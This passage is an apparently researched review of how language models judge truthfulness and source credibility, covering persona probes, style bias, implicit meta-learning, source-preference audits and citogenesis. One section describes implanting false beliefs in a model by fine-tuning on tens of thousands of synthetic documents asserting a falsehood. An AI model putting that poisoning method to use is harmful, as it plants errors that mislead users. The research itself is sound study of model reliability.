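Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, propose that models find clues to a text's truthfulness because truthful authors have features in common. The BBC and the New York Times, for example, share many beliefs and write in a similar formal style. Inferring what kind of author wrote a text should therefore help a model predict it. Joshi and colleagues call a cluster of similar authors a persona. Once a model has inferred a truthful persona from the context, it can continue the text as such authors would, even if it has seen little by that particular author on the subject.

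This would explain how a model could separate truth from falsehood without labels or a single source that is right about everything. It also makes the testable prediction that, before the model writes an answer, it should have some internal sign of whether that answer will be truthful.

Joshi and colleagues looked for this sign in Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often attract false answers. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers applied to the model's internal activations, to predict from the question alone whether Alpaca's answer would be truthful. The best probe reached an F1 score of about 65% (F1 combines false alarms and misses, and 100% is perfect), which is better than guessing but far from reliable. The probes also beat guessing within five of the six largest topic categories, so they were not just detecting which topics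 Alpaca knew best.

Next they fine-tuned Alpaca (trained it further) on truthful answers to 80% of the questions. On the remaining questions, which concerned unrelated facts, the share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74% according to an automatic judge, and from 32% to 58% according to human raters. Fine-tuning on false answers lowered the share to 10% and 7%, respectively. Fine-tuning the model on ordinary questions from two other datasets did not make its answers more truthful.

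Alpaca could not have learned the test answers from the training answers, so something more general must have changed. The model may have learned a habit of answering "no" rather than a concept of truth. Many TruthfulQA questions rest on a false assumption, and Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that "no" is often the right answer. On a separate set of 83 questions about misconceptions, truthful fine-tuning raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. Untruthful fine-tuning had a clear effect, lowering the score to 31%.

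The second half of the hypothesis is that all this depends on truthful authors forming a cluster in the training data. Joshi and colleagues could not control how authors cluster in web text, so they tested this on artificial arithmetic data. Each operator had a true and a false meaning. For example, an operator applied to 3 and 2 might give 5 if the author used the true meaning (addition) and 1 if the author used the false one (subtraction). Every equation began with a symbol for its author.

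In one version of the training data, two authors used the true meaning of every operator at least 80% of the time, and two others used it at most 20% of the time. In the other version, the authors were truthful about separate sets of operators, so no author was generally truthful. The team trained a small model on each version, then trained probes to predict whether the model was about to answer truthfully and tested them on operators the probes had not been trained on. The probes did better in the first version, where the truthful authors formed a cluster.

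A related experiment added authors whose equations covered only three of four operators. When the data contained a truthful cluster, the model extended both truthful and untruthful authors' habits to the fourth operator. Without the cluster, it gave false answers for the most truthful of these authors, because the most similar author in its training data was wrong about that operator. Generalizing from similar authors can therefore produce errors when expertise is narrow, as on the plumbers' forum.

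Joshi and colleagues also found that the model computed both answers before giving one. Probes could recover the true and the false result far better than the result of an unrelated operation, whichever author's symbol came first. If large models work this way, an inferred persona would affect which answer they give without erasing the other, and a little fine-tuning could change which one they give. In this experiment a symbol identified the author, but in real text the model has to infer the author from the writing.

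### Truth or style

None of these experiments shows which feature the model uses to recognize a truthful author. Joshi and colleagues leave this open, but suggest that the probes on Alpaca probably detected style or false assumptions in the question. If the feature is mainly style, good editing will increase the model's trust in false statements as much as in true ones.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, isolated the effect of style by inventing 1,000 people, so that no claim about them was true or false. They wrote conflicting biographies of each person, with different birthplaces, universities and employers. One version might read like a newspaper and the other like a novel. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on both versions, then checked which one it gave more probability. A 50% split would mean no preference.

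| Style that gained | Compared with | Share of facts where it won |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | Novel | 63.9% |
| Newspaper | Social media | 60.7% |
| Scientific report | Novel | 61.8% |
| Scientific report | Social media | 59.1% |
| Good spelling | Poor spelling | 59.5% |

The model showed about equal preference for newspapers and scientific reports. It still favored the newspaper version over the novel version 64.8% of the time when the test sentences were written like a novel, so it was not just matching the style of the question. The preference for newspapers over social media also grew with model size in the Pythia family of open models, reaching 77.3% in a model with 6.9 billion parameters.

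These preferences are sensible on average but can mislead, because spelling and polish are poor guides to accuracy online. A model may discount an accurate but badly spelled post and absorb an error that Wikipedia's volunteers have copyedited but not corrected.

Li and colleagues suspected that models prefer formal text because it tends to agree with the rest of their training data. To test this, they attributed biographies to invented newspapers by beginning each one with "According to" and a newspaper's name. For some people, they added unsourced biographies that agreed with one group of newspapers more often than the other. They then tested which group the model favored on other people, for whom each group had supplied one conflicting biography. The model had almost no preference when the unsourced biographies supported both groups equally, but as the support became more uneven, it increasingly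 favored the group that had agreed with the majority elsewhere. The model could even learn to distinguish issues of a single newspaper by volume number, when those below 1,000 agreed with the majority and later ones did not.

The same method could undo existing preferences. When newspaper-style and novel-style biographies had equal backing, the advantage of newspapers disappeared, and when novels had nine times as much backing, the model came to prefer them. The trust that Li and colleagues measured therefore depends on agreement with the majority, whether or not the majority is right. The Bayesian models in the previous section revise trust in a similar way when a source's claims seem implausible, and they carry the same risk of entrenching a shared mistake. These results come from fine-tuning on artificial biographies, and Li and colleagues lacked the computing budget to test the explanation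 in pretraining.

### Learning a source's track record

A model could come to prefer one of two conflicting texts while learning both together. A stronger form of trust would carry over to later training, so that a source's past record changes how much the model learns from its new claims. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, looked for this effect. Their motivating example is that a Wikipedia article is probably more useful for predicting other text than a post on 4chan, an anonymous message board.

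In implicit meta-learning, a model learns during training to absorb later text from some sources more strongly than text from others. "Meta-learning" means learning how to learn, which usually requires a special algorithm. This form is implicit because it arises from standard next-word prediction alone.

The experiment used six questions about each of 4,000 famous people, covering facts such as occupation, nationality and date of birth. The team replaced the names with meaningless aliases, so a question about Cleopatra might ask what "xyz" did, with the answer "queen". Separate statements, called definitions, linked each alias to a name. Each definition began with one of two tags, random six-character strings that represented two sources. The strings had no prior meaning, so any difference in how the model treated them had to come from the experiment.

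In the first stage, the team fine-tuned the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on definitions and questions as separate texts. One tag marked reliable definitions, so if xyz was defined as Cleopatra, the answers about xyz fitted Cleopatra. Definitions with the other tag were always wrong. For example, abc might be defined as Socrates when the answers about abc described someone who lived in the United Kingdom. Each tag was used for about 1,000 people, with five training questions per person. Neither tag was labelled as reliable, so the model could learn which one was only by connecting the definitions with answers in other texts.

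The second stage consisted only of definitions, with new people and new aliases. The definitions from both tags were now correct, so a model that ignored the tags should have done equally well on both. When the team then asked questions about the new aliases, the model answered more of them correctly for people introduced with the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe the difference as small but significant, and it held up across 20 repetitions with new random tags and new divisions of the people.

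The second stage of training did not reward this behavior, since it contained no questions for the model to predict. The model also fitted the text of both kinds of definition equally well. But it was less likely to use the unreliable source's definitions later because of that source's record, even though the new definitions were accurate.

Several variations help show when this happens:

- **Reliability of the tags.** When each tag was right half the time, the model made no distinction between them. The gap widened as the tags became more informative. When they were right and wrong 95% of the time respectively, the model absorbed false definitions from the usually reliable tag more than true ones from the usually unreliable tag, although training questions about those same aliases pointed the other way.
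- **Model size.** Larger Pythia models showed a stronger effect, which first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters. The task requires the model to know facts about the people already, which may be part of the reason.
- **Batch size.** This is the number of texts that the model processes before each adjustment of its weights. Larger batches weakened the effect, and it practically disappeared when one batch held nearly the whole dataset. But overall performance also fell, so it is hard to isolate the cause.
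- **Word order.** On questions that asked directly for the name behind an alias, the effect appeared only when the name came last in the definition. Models that learn "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A", which fits this result.

The team reproduced the effect in other language models, including Llama 2. It also appeared, weakly, in a small model that they trained from scratch on a number puzzle, and in an image classifier, so it is not limited to one model or to knowledge from pretraining. The result about tags that are 95% reliable is the most worrying for real sources, because it resembles a reader believing a respected newspaper over direct evidence that a particular story is wrong.

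One result fits the paper's title poorly. In the second stage, the team also introduced some people with a third tag that the model had never seen. When asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better with this new tag than with the reliable one. If the first stage had only taught it to discount the unreliable tag, it should have done equally well with both. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain the result, and it reversed when they combined the two stages into one. The two-stage experiment is therefore better evidence for a difference between reliable and unreliable sources than for an advantage of reliable sources over unknown ones.

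### Why the tags might change learning

Krasheninnikov and colleagues consider two main explanations, which could both be true. The first explanation concerns a text's gradient, the direction in which training on that text would move the model's weights. If the gradients for a definition and the questions about it point the same way, learning the definition also improves the answers. The first stage of training may strengthen this alignment more for definitions with the reliable tag.

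They tested this by computing the cosine similarity between the two gradients, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. They measured it for the second-stage people before the model had trained on any text about them. The similarity was higher for definitions with the reliable tag. The effect of batch size is also consistent with this explanation, since theory suggests that training with small batches favors states in which gradients agree. But another measure, the squared distance between the gradients, showed either no difference or a difference in the opposite direction, perhaps because the reliable tag's gradients were also larger. The evidence supports gradient alignment as part of the mechanism but doesn't show what produces the alignment.

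The other explanation is selective retrieval. The model might store definitions from the two tags in different parts of its weights and learn to retrieve from the reliable store when it answers. If so, its activations during a question might encode which tag had introduced the alias. The team trained linear probes to detect this. The probes did no better than guessing under the standard word order, but they succeeded when the alias came before the tag. So in the main experiment the model probably did not recall the tag and then use it to accept or reject the definition. It might still have learned to retrieve only from the reliable store and to get noise when nothing was there, though the probes should arguably have detected that too.

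A more intuitive account is that the model learned what the tags mean, roughly "the following is true" and "the following is false". *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) proposes a version in which the model infers a source's reliability as the best explanation for the pattern in its training data. Krasheninnikov and colleagues find the idea insightful but doubt that it would have predicted their results, since neither stage rewards the model for applying such a meaning to new people.

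How developers could use the effect depends on which account is right. If the model attaches a meaning to the source, naming a well-known source in the text might be enough. If the effect depends on how gradients line up after thousands of checked examples, developers would have to supply a consistent clue and plenty of feedback, perhaps by putting each page's web address before its text during pretraining.

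### When famous names made little difference

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested something closer to the first possibility while studying how to implant false beliefs in a model. They had a language model write 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated a false claim as established fact. One claim was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F, though the typical temperature is 350°F. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. To measure belief, they asked the model about the claim directly, gave it tasks that depended on the claim and challenged its answers.

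The researchers then cited the work on implicit meta-learning and rewrote the documents to make the sources look more or less credible. One version attributed the material to well-known and credible people and institutions, another to believable fictional ones, and a third removed all affiliations and marks of credibility. None of these changes affected how far the model adopted the false claim. A fourth version, which replaced technical language with everyday wording, weakened belief on some tests. This fits the preference for formal styles, but the rewriting also made the documents more generic, and the largest drop came on a test that showed the model highly technical text.

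Other features mattered much more. Slocum and colleagues took poor documents, with contradictions, vague statements and unfilled placeholders such as "[Name Here]", and had a model improve one feature at a time. Making the documents agree with the false story or state it more directly strengthened the trained model's belief substantially, while making them more realistic did much less. With the total fixed at 40,000 documents, using more kinds of document hardly changed the trained model's answers to direct questions but made it apply the claim more widely.

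At first sight, this contradicts the finding that a source's record affects how much a model learns from it. The experiments differ in several ways, however:

| | Krasheninnikov and colleagues | Slocum and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Clue to the source | A random tag at the start of each definition | Names, institutions and wording within the documents |
| Evidence of reliability | Thousands of answers that matched or contradicted the tags | Whatever the model had learned before the experiment |
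| Text for each new claim | One short definition, repeated in 10 passes | 40,000 documents |
| Model | Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters |

The amount of text is probably the most important difference. Suppose an ideal reader initially gives a claim one chance in a million and treats each document as independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of only 2. Twenty documents would bring the reader to about even odds, and forty would leave almost no doubt. More credible sources would convince the reader sooner, but after 40,000 documents the reader would be almost certain either way. Training does not follow Bayes' rule, but a large number of documents could hide an effect of credibility in the same way. A reader who knew that all the documents came from one invented story would set c close to 1 and count them as roughly one document, regardless of the sources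 they were attributed to.

The studies also differ in feedback. Krasheninnikov and colleagues gave their model a clear record of each tag's reliability, while Slocum and colleagues relied on reputations from pretraining. An institution's name is a much noisier clue there, because articles mention universities and experts for many reasons, and false stories mention them too. Model size is unlikely to explain the discrepancy, since the effect of the tags grew with size.

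The two findings are compatible. Ordinary training can make a model sensitive to a source's track record when the clue is clean and other text repeatedly confirms it. But a famous name inside a document did not noticeably affect learning when thousands of documents repeated the claim. Slocum and colleagues' result counts against the stronger idea that pretraining already makes models discount claims whose sources are obscure or missing. A closer test would give a model only a few documents for each claim, have real outlets contradict one another, and swap the outlets' names between the two sides.

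A model may use a source's reputation when it answers a question, even if that reputation had little effect on what the model absorbed in training. When a prompt contains conflicting claims and names their sources, the 13 models in *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) follow a consistent ranking of source credibility.

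## Measuring which sources a model prefers

A developer who wants to change how a model treats sources should first measure its source preference, the shift in its answer when conflicting claims are attributed to different sources. Showing the model two conflicting pages and noting which one its answer follows does not isolate this preference, because the model may already know the answer from training, find one claim more plausible, or favor whichever page comes first. Schuster, Gautam and Markert designed an audit that deals with each of these problems in *Whose Facts Win?*.

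### An audit built on invented facts

The team started with 373 fictional people, buildings, products and other entities from an existing dataset. They changed one attribute of an entity at a time to another plausible value, which produced 7,440 conflicting pairs, and one of them checked the alternatives by hand. In one pair, two tables describe a small-business owner called Sarah Kim and agree on everything except her date of birth, which is October 1986 in one and August 1987 in the other. No model could have learned the right answer in training, because there isn't one, and the plain tables don't differ in writing style.

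The sources are fictional too, and come in four types:

- government agencies, such as the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights
- newspapers, with common newspaper names and made-up towns
- individual people, with common American first and last names
- social media users, with names like @GrantedMortal7505 that imitate Reddit's automatic suggestions

Invented names make it possible to study newspapers in general, without the politics or fame of any particular one.

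The model reads both tables and a question such as "What is the date of birth of Sarah Kim?", then has to answer A or B. Instead of collecting written answers, the team recorded the probability that the model gave to each letter and rescaled the two to add up to 100%. They did this once with no sources (context C) and once with a source named above each table (context C′). If A is the value that the first source supports, the source preference for that pair is:

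SP = P(A | C′) − P(A | C)

A positive result means the first source increased support for its value more than the second source did for its own. The team ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

Suppose that when neither table has a source, a model gives a 60% probability to the value in whichever table comes first. When a newspaper's table comes first and a social media user's second, the newspaper's value gets 75%, a preference of 15 points. In the other order, the newspaper's value rises from 40% to about 57%, a preference of 17 points, so the average preference is 16 points. Anyone who looked only at the final probabilities would see a large lead for the newspaper in one order and a small one in the other, although the source had nearly the same effect in both.

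Schuster and colleagues also checked that the models could do the task. Every model identified the type of an invented source at least 98% of the time and always read the correct value from a single table. Without sources, the models chose the altered values about as often as the originals (between 48.7% and 53.6% of the time), so neither set was noticeably more plausible.

### What 13 models preferred

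The audit covered 13 open-weight models with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. All of them gave more support to a claim with a named source of any type than to one marked "No source available". When both claims had sources, the models overall ranked government first and newspapers second, with individual people and social media users below them in no clear order. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. Every model's preferences were also consistent, so a model that preferred government to newspapers and newspapers to individuals also preferred government to individuals.

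The team measured agreement between the models' rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and 0 when they show no overall agreement. W was 0.74. For 13 rankings, that corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.72 between pairs of rankings, so the models agreed closely but not completely.

All the models also tended to prefer popular sources, meaning newspapers with a large circulation and social media users with many followers. The preference disappeared when the team relabeled the circulation figure as an article ID, so large numbers alone did not cause it. Personal details had much weaker effects. Most models slightly preferred women, older people, people with academic titles and newspapers from the same place as the entity.

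The overall ranking stayed the same when Schuster and colleagues reworded the instructions or replaced the letters A and B with numbers. But when they removed all mention of sources from the instructions and from the unattributed tables, the preference for institutions' claims over unattributed ones became weaker, and naming an individual as the source no longer reliably helped a claim. A developer should therefore run the audit with the prompt the finished product will use. Repetition affected the ranking more than these prompt changes did, since repeating a social media user's claim could reverse it.

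A forced choice might create a preference that would vanish if the model could decline to answer. The team therefore added a third option, "Can't be answered", which is the sensible choice when two unsourced tables are equally plausible. In that situation, eight of the 13 models gave it less than 10% probability, and only Qwen2.5 32B gave it more than half (59%). Adding sources made little difference for most models. Abstention, which means declining to answer because the available evidence is not good enough, was therefore rare. With the third option available, 11 models still ranked the source types in the same order as before.

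All the models date from 2024 or early 2025, and the team did not let them reason step by step before answering. Newer systems may abstain more often or weigh sources differently.

### Asking a model whom it trusts

Asking a model which sources it considers credible would be much easier. Schuster and colleagues tried 20 versions of the question, such as "Who would you consider a more credible informant?", each followed by two names and no conflicting facts. They then compared the answers with the models' behavior in the audit for each of 15 source contrasts in each of 13 models, 195 comparisons in all.

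In 139 of them (71%), the stated preference had the same direction as the behavior but was significantly stronger. In 38 (19%), the model significantly preferred one source when asked and the other when it had to settle a conflict. For example, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 70B favored younger people's claims over older people's in the audit, but chose older people when asked who was more credible. Direct questions also made the models look more alike, raising Kendall's W across these contrasts from 0.59 to 0.77. An auditor who relied on direct questions would usually get the direction right, but would overestimate the size of the preference and miss many of the unusual cases that an audit is meant to find.

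Other researchers found similar gaps with real material. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, asked models to rate how convincing individual web paragraphs were on a scale from 1 to 5. The ratings had little relation to which paragraphs determined the models' answers. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, compared 12 models' stated rankings of real news outlets, journals and shops with the choices the models made between items from those sources. Agreement between the two varied widely. When asked directly, GPT-4.1 Mini favored accounts with fewer followers, but it gave more weight to high follower counts when choosing between articles.

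When asked directly about a source, a model may repeat what people commonly say about the source's reputation. In a real task, the source's name is one short line among hundreds of words, and the model may make little use of it. Researchers can use a questionnaire to help choose which contrasts to test, but they still need to run the tests.

### What wins among real web pages

Wan and colleagues had earlier tested models on real web pages, which are much closer to web search than tables about fictional people. To build their dataset, ConflictingQA, they used GPT-4 to write contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and used Google to find pages arguing each side. They took the passage most relevant to the question from each page. After filtering, the dataset for the Llama 2 Chat model had 238 questions and 2,208 paragraphs.

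The model read one paragraph supporting "yes" and one supporting "no", then answered the question. A paragraph's win rate is the share of its pairings in which the model's answer agreed with it. Each paragraph in the analysis was paired with at least five opposing paragraphs, and each pair was shown in both orders.

A paragraph's similarity to the question was strongly associated with its win rate in every model except GPT-4. Readability and variety of vocabulary did not show a strong association. To test for causation, the team edited the paragraphs and compared the effects with those of a control edit, which added "Thanks for reading!" at the end. Adding scientific references or making the tone more objective had a neutral or negative effect. Adding an opening sentence that said which question the text was about raised the win rate substantially, though it supplied no evidence. A website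 owner could make the same edit to any page, whether or not the page is accurate.

These results don't show how much weight the models gave to sources, because the team withheld web addresses and publication dates. Some edits also rewrote the whole paragraph, which could have changed more than its style. The finding is useful mainly as a warning about audits that use real pages. If a model prefers a government page to a forum thread in such an audit, the reason may be that the government page answers the question more directly.

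### Real outlets and the politics of their names

Khan and colleagues wrote pairs of articles with the same meaning, attached a different outlet's name to each, and asked models to pick the one with higher journalistic standards. They repeated the test with research papers and products. Larger models generally had strong preferences that were similar from model to model, while small models often had weak ones.

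The preferences also changed sensibly with the subject, which a single ranking of sources would not show. Models chose the New England Journal of Medicine 96% of the time for papers on health, but only 19% of the time for papers on computer vision. They chose the electronics chain Best Buy 97% of the time for electronics and 51% of the time for groceries.

Whether a model recognized a source depended on how the source's name appeared. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name, but only 53% under its handle on X. Models can therefore fail to recognize a genuine source under an unfamiliar name, and Khan and colleagues warn that impostors could exploit familiar-looking names.

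This design separates the source from the content, but it does not measure whether the model believes the source. An outlet's reputation is relevant to a question about journalistic standards, so choosing the more respected name is reasonable when the articles are otherwise equivalent. A model that makes this choice might still reject that outlet's version of a disputed fact.

Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, studied a more natural task. They gave five models 1,340 questions about events in 2024, each with one article from a left-leaning American outlet and one from a right-leaning outlet. The models wrote answers with citations, and the team calculated a citation preference index:

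CPI = (left citations − right citations) / (left citations + right citations) × 100%

The index ranged from 4.97% for Qwen2.5 7B to 10.64% for Qwen2.5 14B. At 10.64%, about 55 of every 100 citations went to left-leaning outlets and 45 to right-leaning ones. The difference is consistent but modest. Conventional search rankers showed a smaller difference, with values between −2.84% and 1.64%.

Removing the outlets' names reduced the models' preference substantially but left a slight lean to the left. Swapping the names between the two articles shifted the index by about the same amount again, so more of the citations went to articles originally from right-leaning outlets. GPT-4o identified an article's political side 64% of the time from its text alone and 99.8% of the time from the outlet's name alone.

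Khan and colleagues found a similar pattern with news coverage of 3,855 events. For each event, the models chose one of three articles, which came from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Most of the larger models favored the left-leaning and centrist outlets, and swapping the labels changed which articles they chose. Telling the models to avoid bias did little in this experiment and usually increased the imbalance in Dai and colleagues', so a general instruction to be neutral is a poor remedy.

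In both studies, an outlet's name could change a model's choice when the text stayed the same, but neither can show whether the models respond to politics itself. Real outlets differ in fame and reputation for accuracy as well as politics, so a model that favored well-known outlets could appear to favor the left if the left-leaning outlets in the sample were better known. Invented newspapers avoid this problem, but they can't show how a model treats a particular real one. A citation is also weaker evidence of belief than an answer, because a model can cite an article to disagree with it.

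### Where Reddit ranks

Most of these tests leave out the sources described in the first section. Schuster and colleagues included social media users but no forum threads or wikis. Khan and colleagues ranked news outlets, academic venues and shops. The clearest result for a named forum comes from *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026), which tested 12 models on 4,822 requests for products, places to stay or academic papers. Each model searched the live web and selected results to show the user.

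The team compared results from different sites that another model, which could not see the sources, had judged to meet the same requirements. They rotated each list so that every result appeared in every position. They then fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which rates competitors from many paired contests, much as chess rating systems do. The final score estimates how many percentage points more often a model would select a site's results than those of an average site.

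Reddit scored below zero for all 12 models in all three kinds of search. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the models, with two other sites for comparison.

| Search | Reddit | A favored site | Another site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | −37 to −13 | Walmart: +11 to +25 | New York Times: −17 to +3 |
| Accommodation | −51 to −24 | Booking.com: +6 to +21 | Rick Steves: −44 to −18 |
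| Academic papers | −38 to −21 | arXiv: +16 to +34 | Medium: −26 to −5 |

Reddit's low scores in searches for accommodation seem to reflect a preference for certain types of page as well as distrust of forums. The website of Rick Steves, a well-known travel writer, scored almost as badly. A user who wants a hotel probably wants a page about one hotel or a page where they can book it. An article or thread that mentions a suitable hotel may meet every listed requirement and still be the wrong kind of result.

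Further tests showed that the names themselves affect models' choices. Hiding web addresses and site names lowered the scores of favored sites by an average of 5.8 points and raised those of disfavored sites by 5.9. In another test, the team took one result from a favored site and one from a disfavored site, then swapped the sites' names and addresses. In all 36 combinations of model and search type, the model selected the same result more often when it carried the favored site's name and address, by 2.5 to 64.7 points. These figures cover all favored and disfavored sites together, so they don't show how much of Reddit's low score comes from its name.

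The preference was strong enough to override a better match. When one result met one fewer requirement than the other and the model selected only one of them, in the median case it chose the worse result 68% of the time if that result came from the favored site and 2% of the time if it came from the disfavored site. Relevance mattered a great deal when Wan and colleagues hid the sources, but a model that can see them does not always choose the more relevant result.

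Models favor some sources partly because they are guessing at missing information. In shopping searches, models sometimes justified choosing a favored shop by reasoning that its prices are usually low, even though the result listed no price. When Song and colleagues added the same acceptable price to both products, the preference fell by 3 to 28 points in all five models they tested. It is sensible to use a shop's reputation to estimate a missing price if the reputation is accurate, but a model should give it little weight when the actual price is available.

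Song and colleagues list the 20 most common sites for each of the three kinds of search. Wikipedia is not on any of the lists, which is unsurprising because people do not buy products or book rooms there. None of the studies in this section reports where Wikipedia would rank.

### Why a ranking does not measure reliability

A critic could object that these audits rank types of source, while reliability depends on the topic, the language and the particular author. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge this by citing a 1951 study in which Americans considered the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper Pravda. The models usually rank newspapers above individuals, the opposite of the order in that example.

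Wikipedia's language editions differ, so a single preference score for Wikipedia would average over those differences. In the Icelandic study by Einarsson and colleagues described earlier, an expert who reviewed answers complained that the use of sources in the Icelandic Wikipedia is not always well reviewed. Another expert noted that articles in different languages do not always contain the same information.

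Government sources may also have ranked first in the audit partly because the agencies were relevant to the facts. The team matched agencies to the type of entity, so the source for a date of birth might be a civil registry, which records births. A less relevant agency, such as a highways department, might have ranked lower.

The objection is correct, but it limits what an audit can prove without making it useless. Source preference describes the model's behavior, and likelihood ratios supply the standard for judging it. Suppose that exactly one of two conflicting values is right, and that the sources reached them independently. Then:

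posterior odds of A over B = prior odds × (likelihood ratio of A's source / likelihood ratio of B's source)

In the worked example above, naming the sources doubled the odds of the newspaper's value in both orders, from 1.5 to 3 and from about 0.67 to 1.33. That would be right if the newspaper had a likelihood ratio of 4 on such claims and the social media user had a ratio of 2. If the user were a local historian with a ratio of 8, the odds should have halved. The audit measures the ratio implied by the model's behavior, but finding the correct ratio still requires someone to check a sample of each source's claims.

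An auditor can detect some faults even without that information. A model is missing something relevant if it favors a newspaper by the same amount on every subject, or if it treats a specialist forum the same as a joke forum. An average over thousands of pairs can hide both faults, so auditors should report results by topic as well as overall.

Extending the audit to open-edit sources would be straightforward. An auditor could keep the tables about invented entities, but attribute one to Wikipedia, a named Reddit community or an unsigned post, and the other to a newspaper or government agency. Repeating the test with an invented wiki would help separate the effect of open editing from that of Wikipedia's fame. The auditor could then vary the subject and the language edition, and compare the size of each shift in the model's preference with the accuracy of real claims from the same sources.

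## Copies, mirrors and repeated claims

Most of the tests described so far showed a model each claim once. On the open web, a claim from Wikipedia or a forum often appears on many other pages, and a reader usually can't tell which of them copied it. A newspaper can demand that a website take down an unlicensed copy of an article, but Wikipedia's contributors publish under a Creative Commons licence, which lets anyone republish their text if they give credit, though some republishers don't. The chance that a second page copied the first, c in the earlier formula, is therefore often high for open-edit sources.

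### How an error becomes its own evidence

Copies can also come back to Wikipedia as footnotes. Someone adds a claim without a source, a journalist repeats it without mentioning Wikipedia, and an editor then cites the article to support the claim. The cartoonist Randall Munroe named this "citogenesis" in a 2011 comic. The footnote seems to show independent support, although the claim has only one origin.

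One well-documented case concerns the launch year of the Casio F-91W, a cheap digital watch. Casio's *F-91W watches* gives the year as 1989. According to Wikipedia's list of citogenesis incidents, the encyclopedia's article on the watch gave 1991 from March 2009. The BBC repeated the error in a 2011 article, probably after consulting Wikipedia, and so did The Guardian and Bloomberg. Primary sources repeatedly confirmed 1989 to people who asked, but the BBC article made the error hard to remove because Wikipedia's editors usually treat the BBC as reliable. In June 2019, Phillip Moyer of KSNV, a Las Vegas television station, published an article about the mistake, which editors could cite, and they restored the correct year that month.

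The order of events is the best clue. The BBC article was written in 2011, two years after the edit, so any copying between them must have been by the BBC. That doesn't prove copying, since a reporter might have checked the date separately, but it raises c considerably. A model given only the Wikipedia article and the BBC article in, say, 2015 would have had two respected sources in agreement and no sign of which had the date first.

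Copies of a claim can remain after the original is deleted. In 2007, someone edited Wikipedia's article on rabbits to say that people in parts of northern Canada call a group of rabbits a "fluffle". Editors removed the statement in 2010, but it returned in 2015 with a source from 2011. In 2023, the linguist Ben Zimmer traced the word to the 2007 edit. By then people were using the word, including in several books, which makes the claim unusually awkward to correct.

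### What repetition does to a model's answer

*Whose Facts Win?* tested whether copies sway models in the same way. Schuster, Gautam and Markert took conflicts between a government agency and a social media user, the source types that models generally ranked highest and lowest. They strengthened the social media side in three ways and measured how far each change moved a model's source preference from the baseline, where each side had one table and one source.

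| Social media side | Number of users | Times the table appeared | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user's table, shown twice | 1 | 2 | 30.04 points |
| Identical tables from two users | 2 | 2 | 33.90 points |
| One table with both users named above it | 2 | 1 | 6.17 points |

All 13 models switched to the social media value whenever its table appeared twice, even if both copies came from the same user. When two users shared one table, the models kept the government value.

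The two-user, two-table version alone cannot show whether the models followed the majority of sources or were affected by reading the same text twice. Two other versions separate these explanations. One shows a single user's table twice, and the other names two users above a single table. The results suggest that repeated text caused most of the effect, since attributing the second copy to a new user added only about 4 points.

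Under the copying formula, a second copy from the same user has c = 1 and should cause no shift, but showing one person's table twice caused a 30-point shift. Two independent users should have the same effect whether their names appear above one table or two, yet the average effect was more than five times as large with two tables. The two users' independence is debatable, since identical tables might suggest copying, but that can't justify the 30-point shift, which involved only one user.

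Models also favored the repeated table when it had no source and the competing table did. The bias was stronger when neither table had a source, so naming a source for the competing table reduced it somewhat. Schuster and colleagues compare this to the illusory truth effect in people, who tend to rate a statement as more accurate if they have encountered it before. They cite a 1992 study in which this effect outweighed the credibility of the source.

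### Instructions and retraining

The simplest remedy is to tell the model about the problem. Schuster and colleagues instructed models to identify which sources supported each answer, assess their credibility and disregard simple repetition. This moved all four model families back towards their original preferences, but fully restored the original ranking only in the largest Llama model. The instruction also generally reduced the effect of one user's repeated table more than that of two different users' tables, which is sensible because a second user may provide real evidence. A shorter instruction that mentioned credibility but not repetition worked slightly less well.

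The team then retrained Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models in the audit, by distillation, in which a "student" model learns to reproduce a "teacher" model's outputs. The teacher was the original model with its weights frozen, and the student was the same model with a small set of added trainable weights. The team trained the student to answer a prompt containing a repeated table as the teacher would answer it without the repetition.

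Each training example had two versions: C′U, with one table from each source, and C′R, which repeated one of the tables at random. If T is the teacher's pair of probabilities for answers A and B, and S is the student's, the training objective was to minimize:

L = λ × KL(T(C′U) ‖ S(C′U)) + (1 − λ) × KL(T(C′U) ‖ S(C′R))

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match. The first term keeps the student's ordinary answers close to the teacher's. The second term penalizes the student when repetition changes its answer. With λ set to 0.2, the second term had four times the weight of the first.

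Suppose the teacher gives the government's value a 60% probability when each table appears once. The student also gives it 60% in that case, but only 30% when the social media table appears twice. The first term is then zero. The second is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.3) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.7), or about 0.19, so the loss is 0.8 × 0.19, or about 0.15. Training reduces that loss by moving the student's 30% back towards 60%. The objective doesn't use the right answer, so the student keeps the teacher's preferences, including any bad ones.

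The training set contained 1,500 conflicts about 12 invented entities, with newspapers and individuals as the sources. After the main training, the team ran 200 more steps using only the first term, to protect the original preferences. They tested the retrained model on the other 361 entities, with government and social media sources absent from training, and averaged seven runs. They also gave it the shorter credibility instruction.

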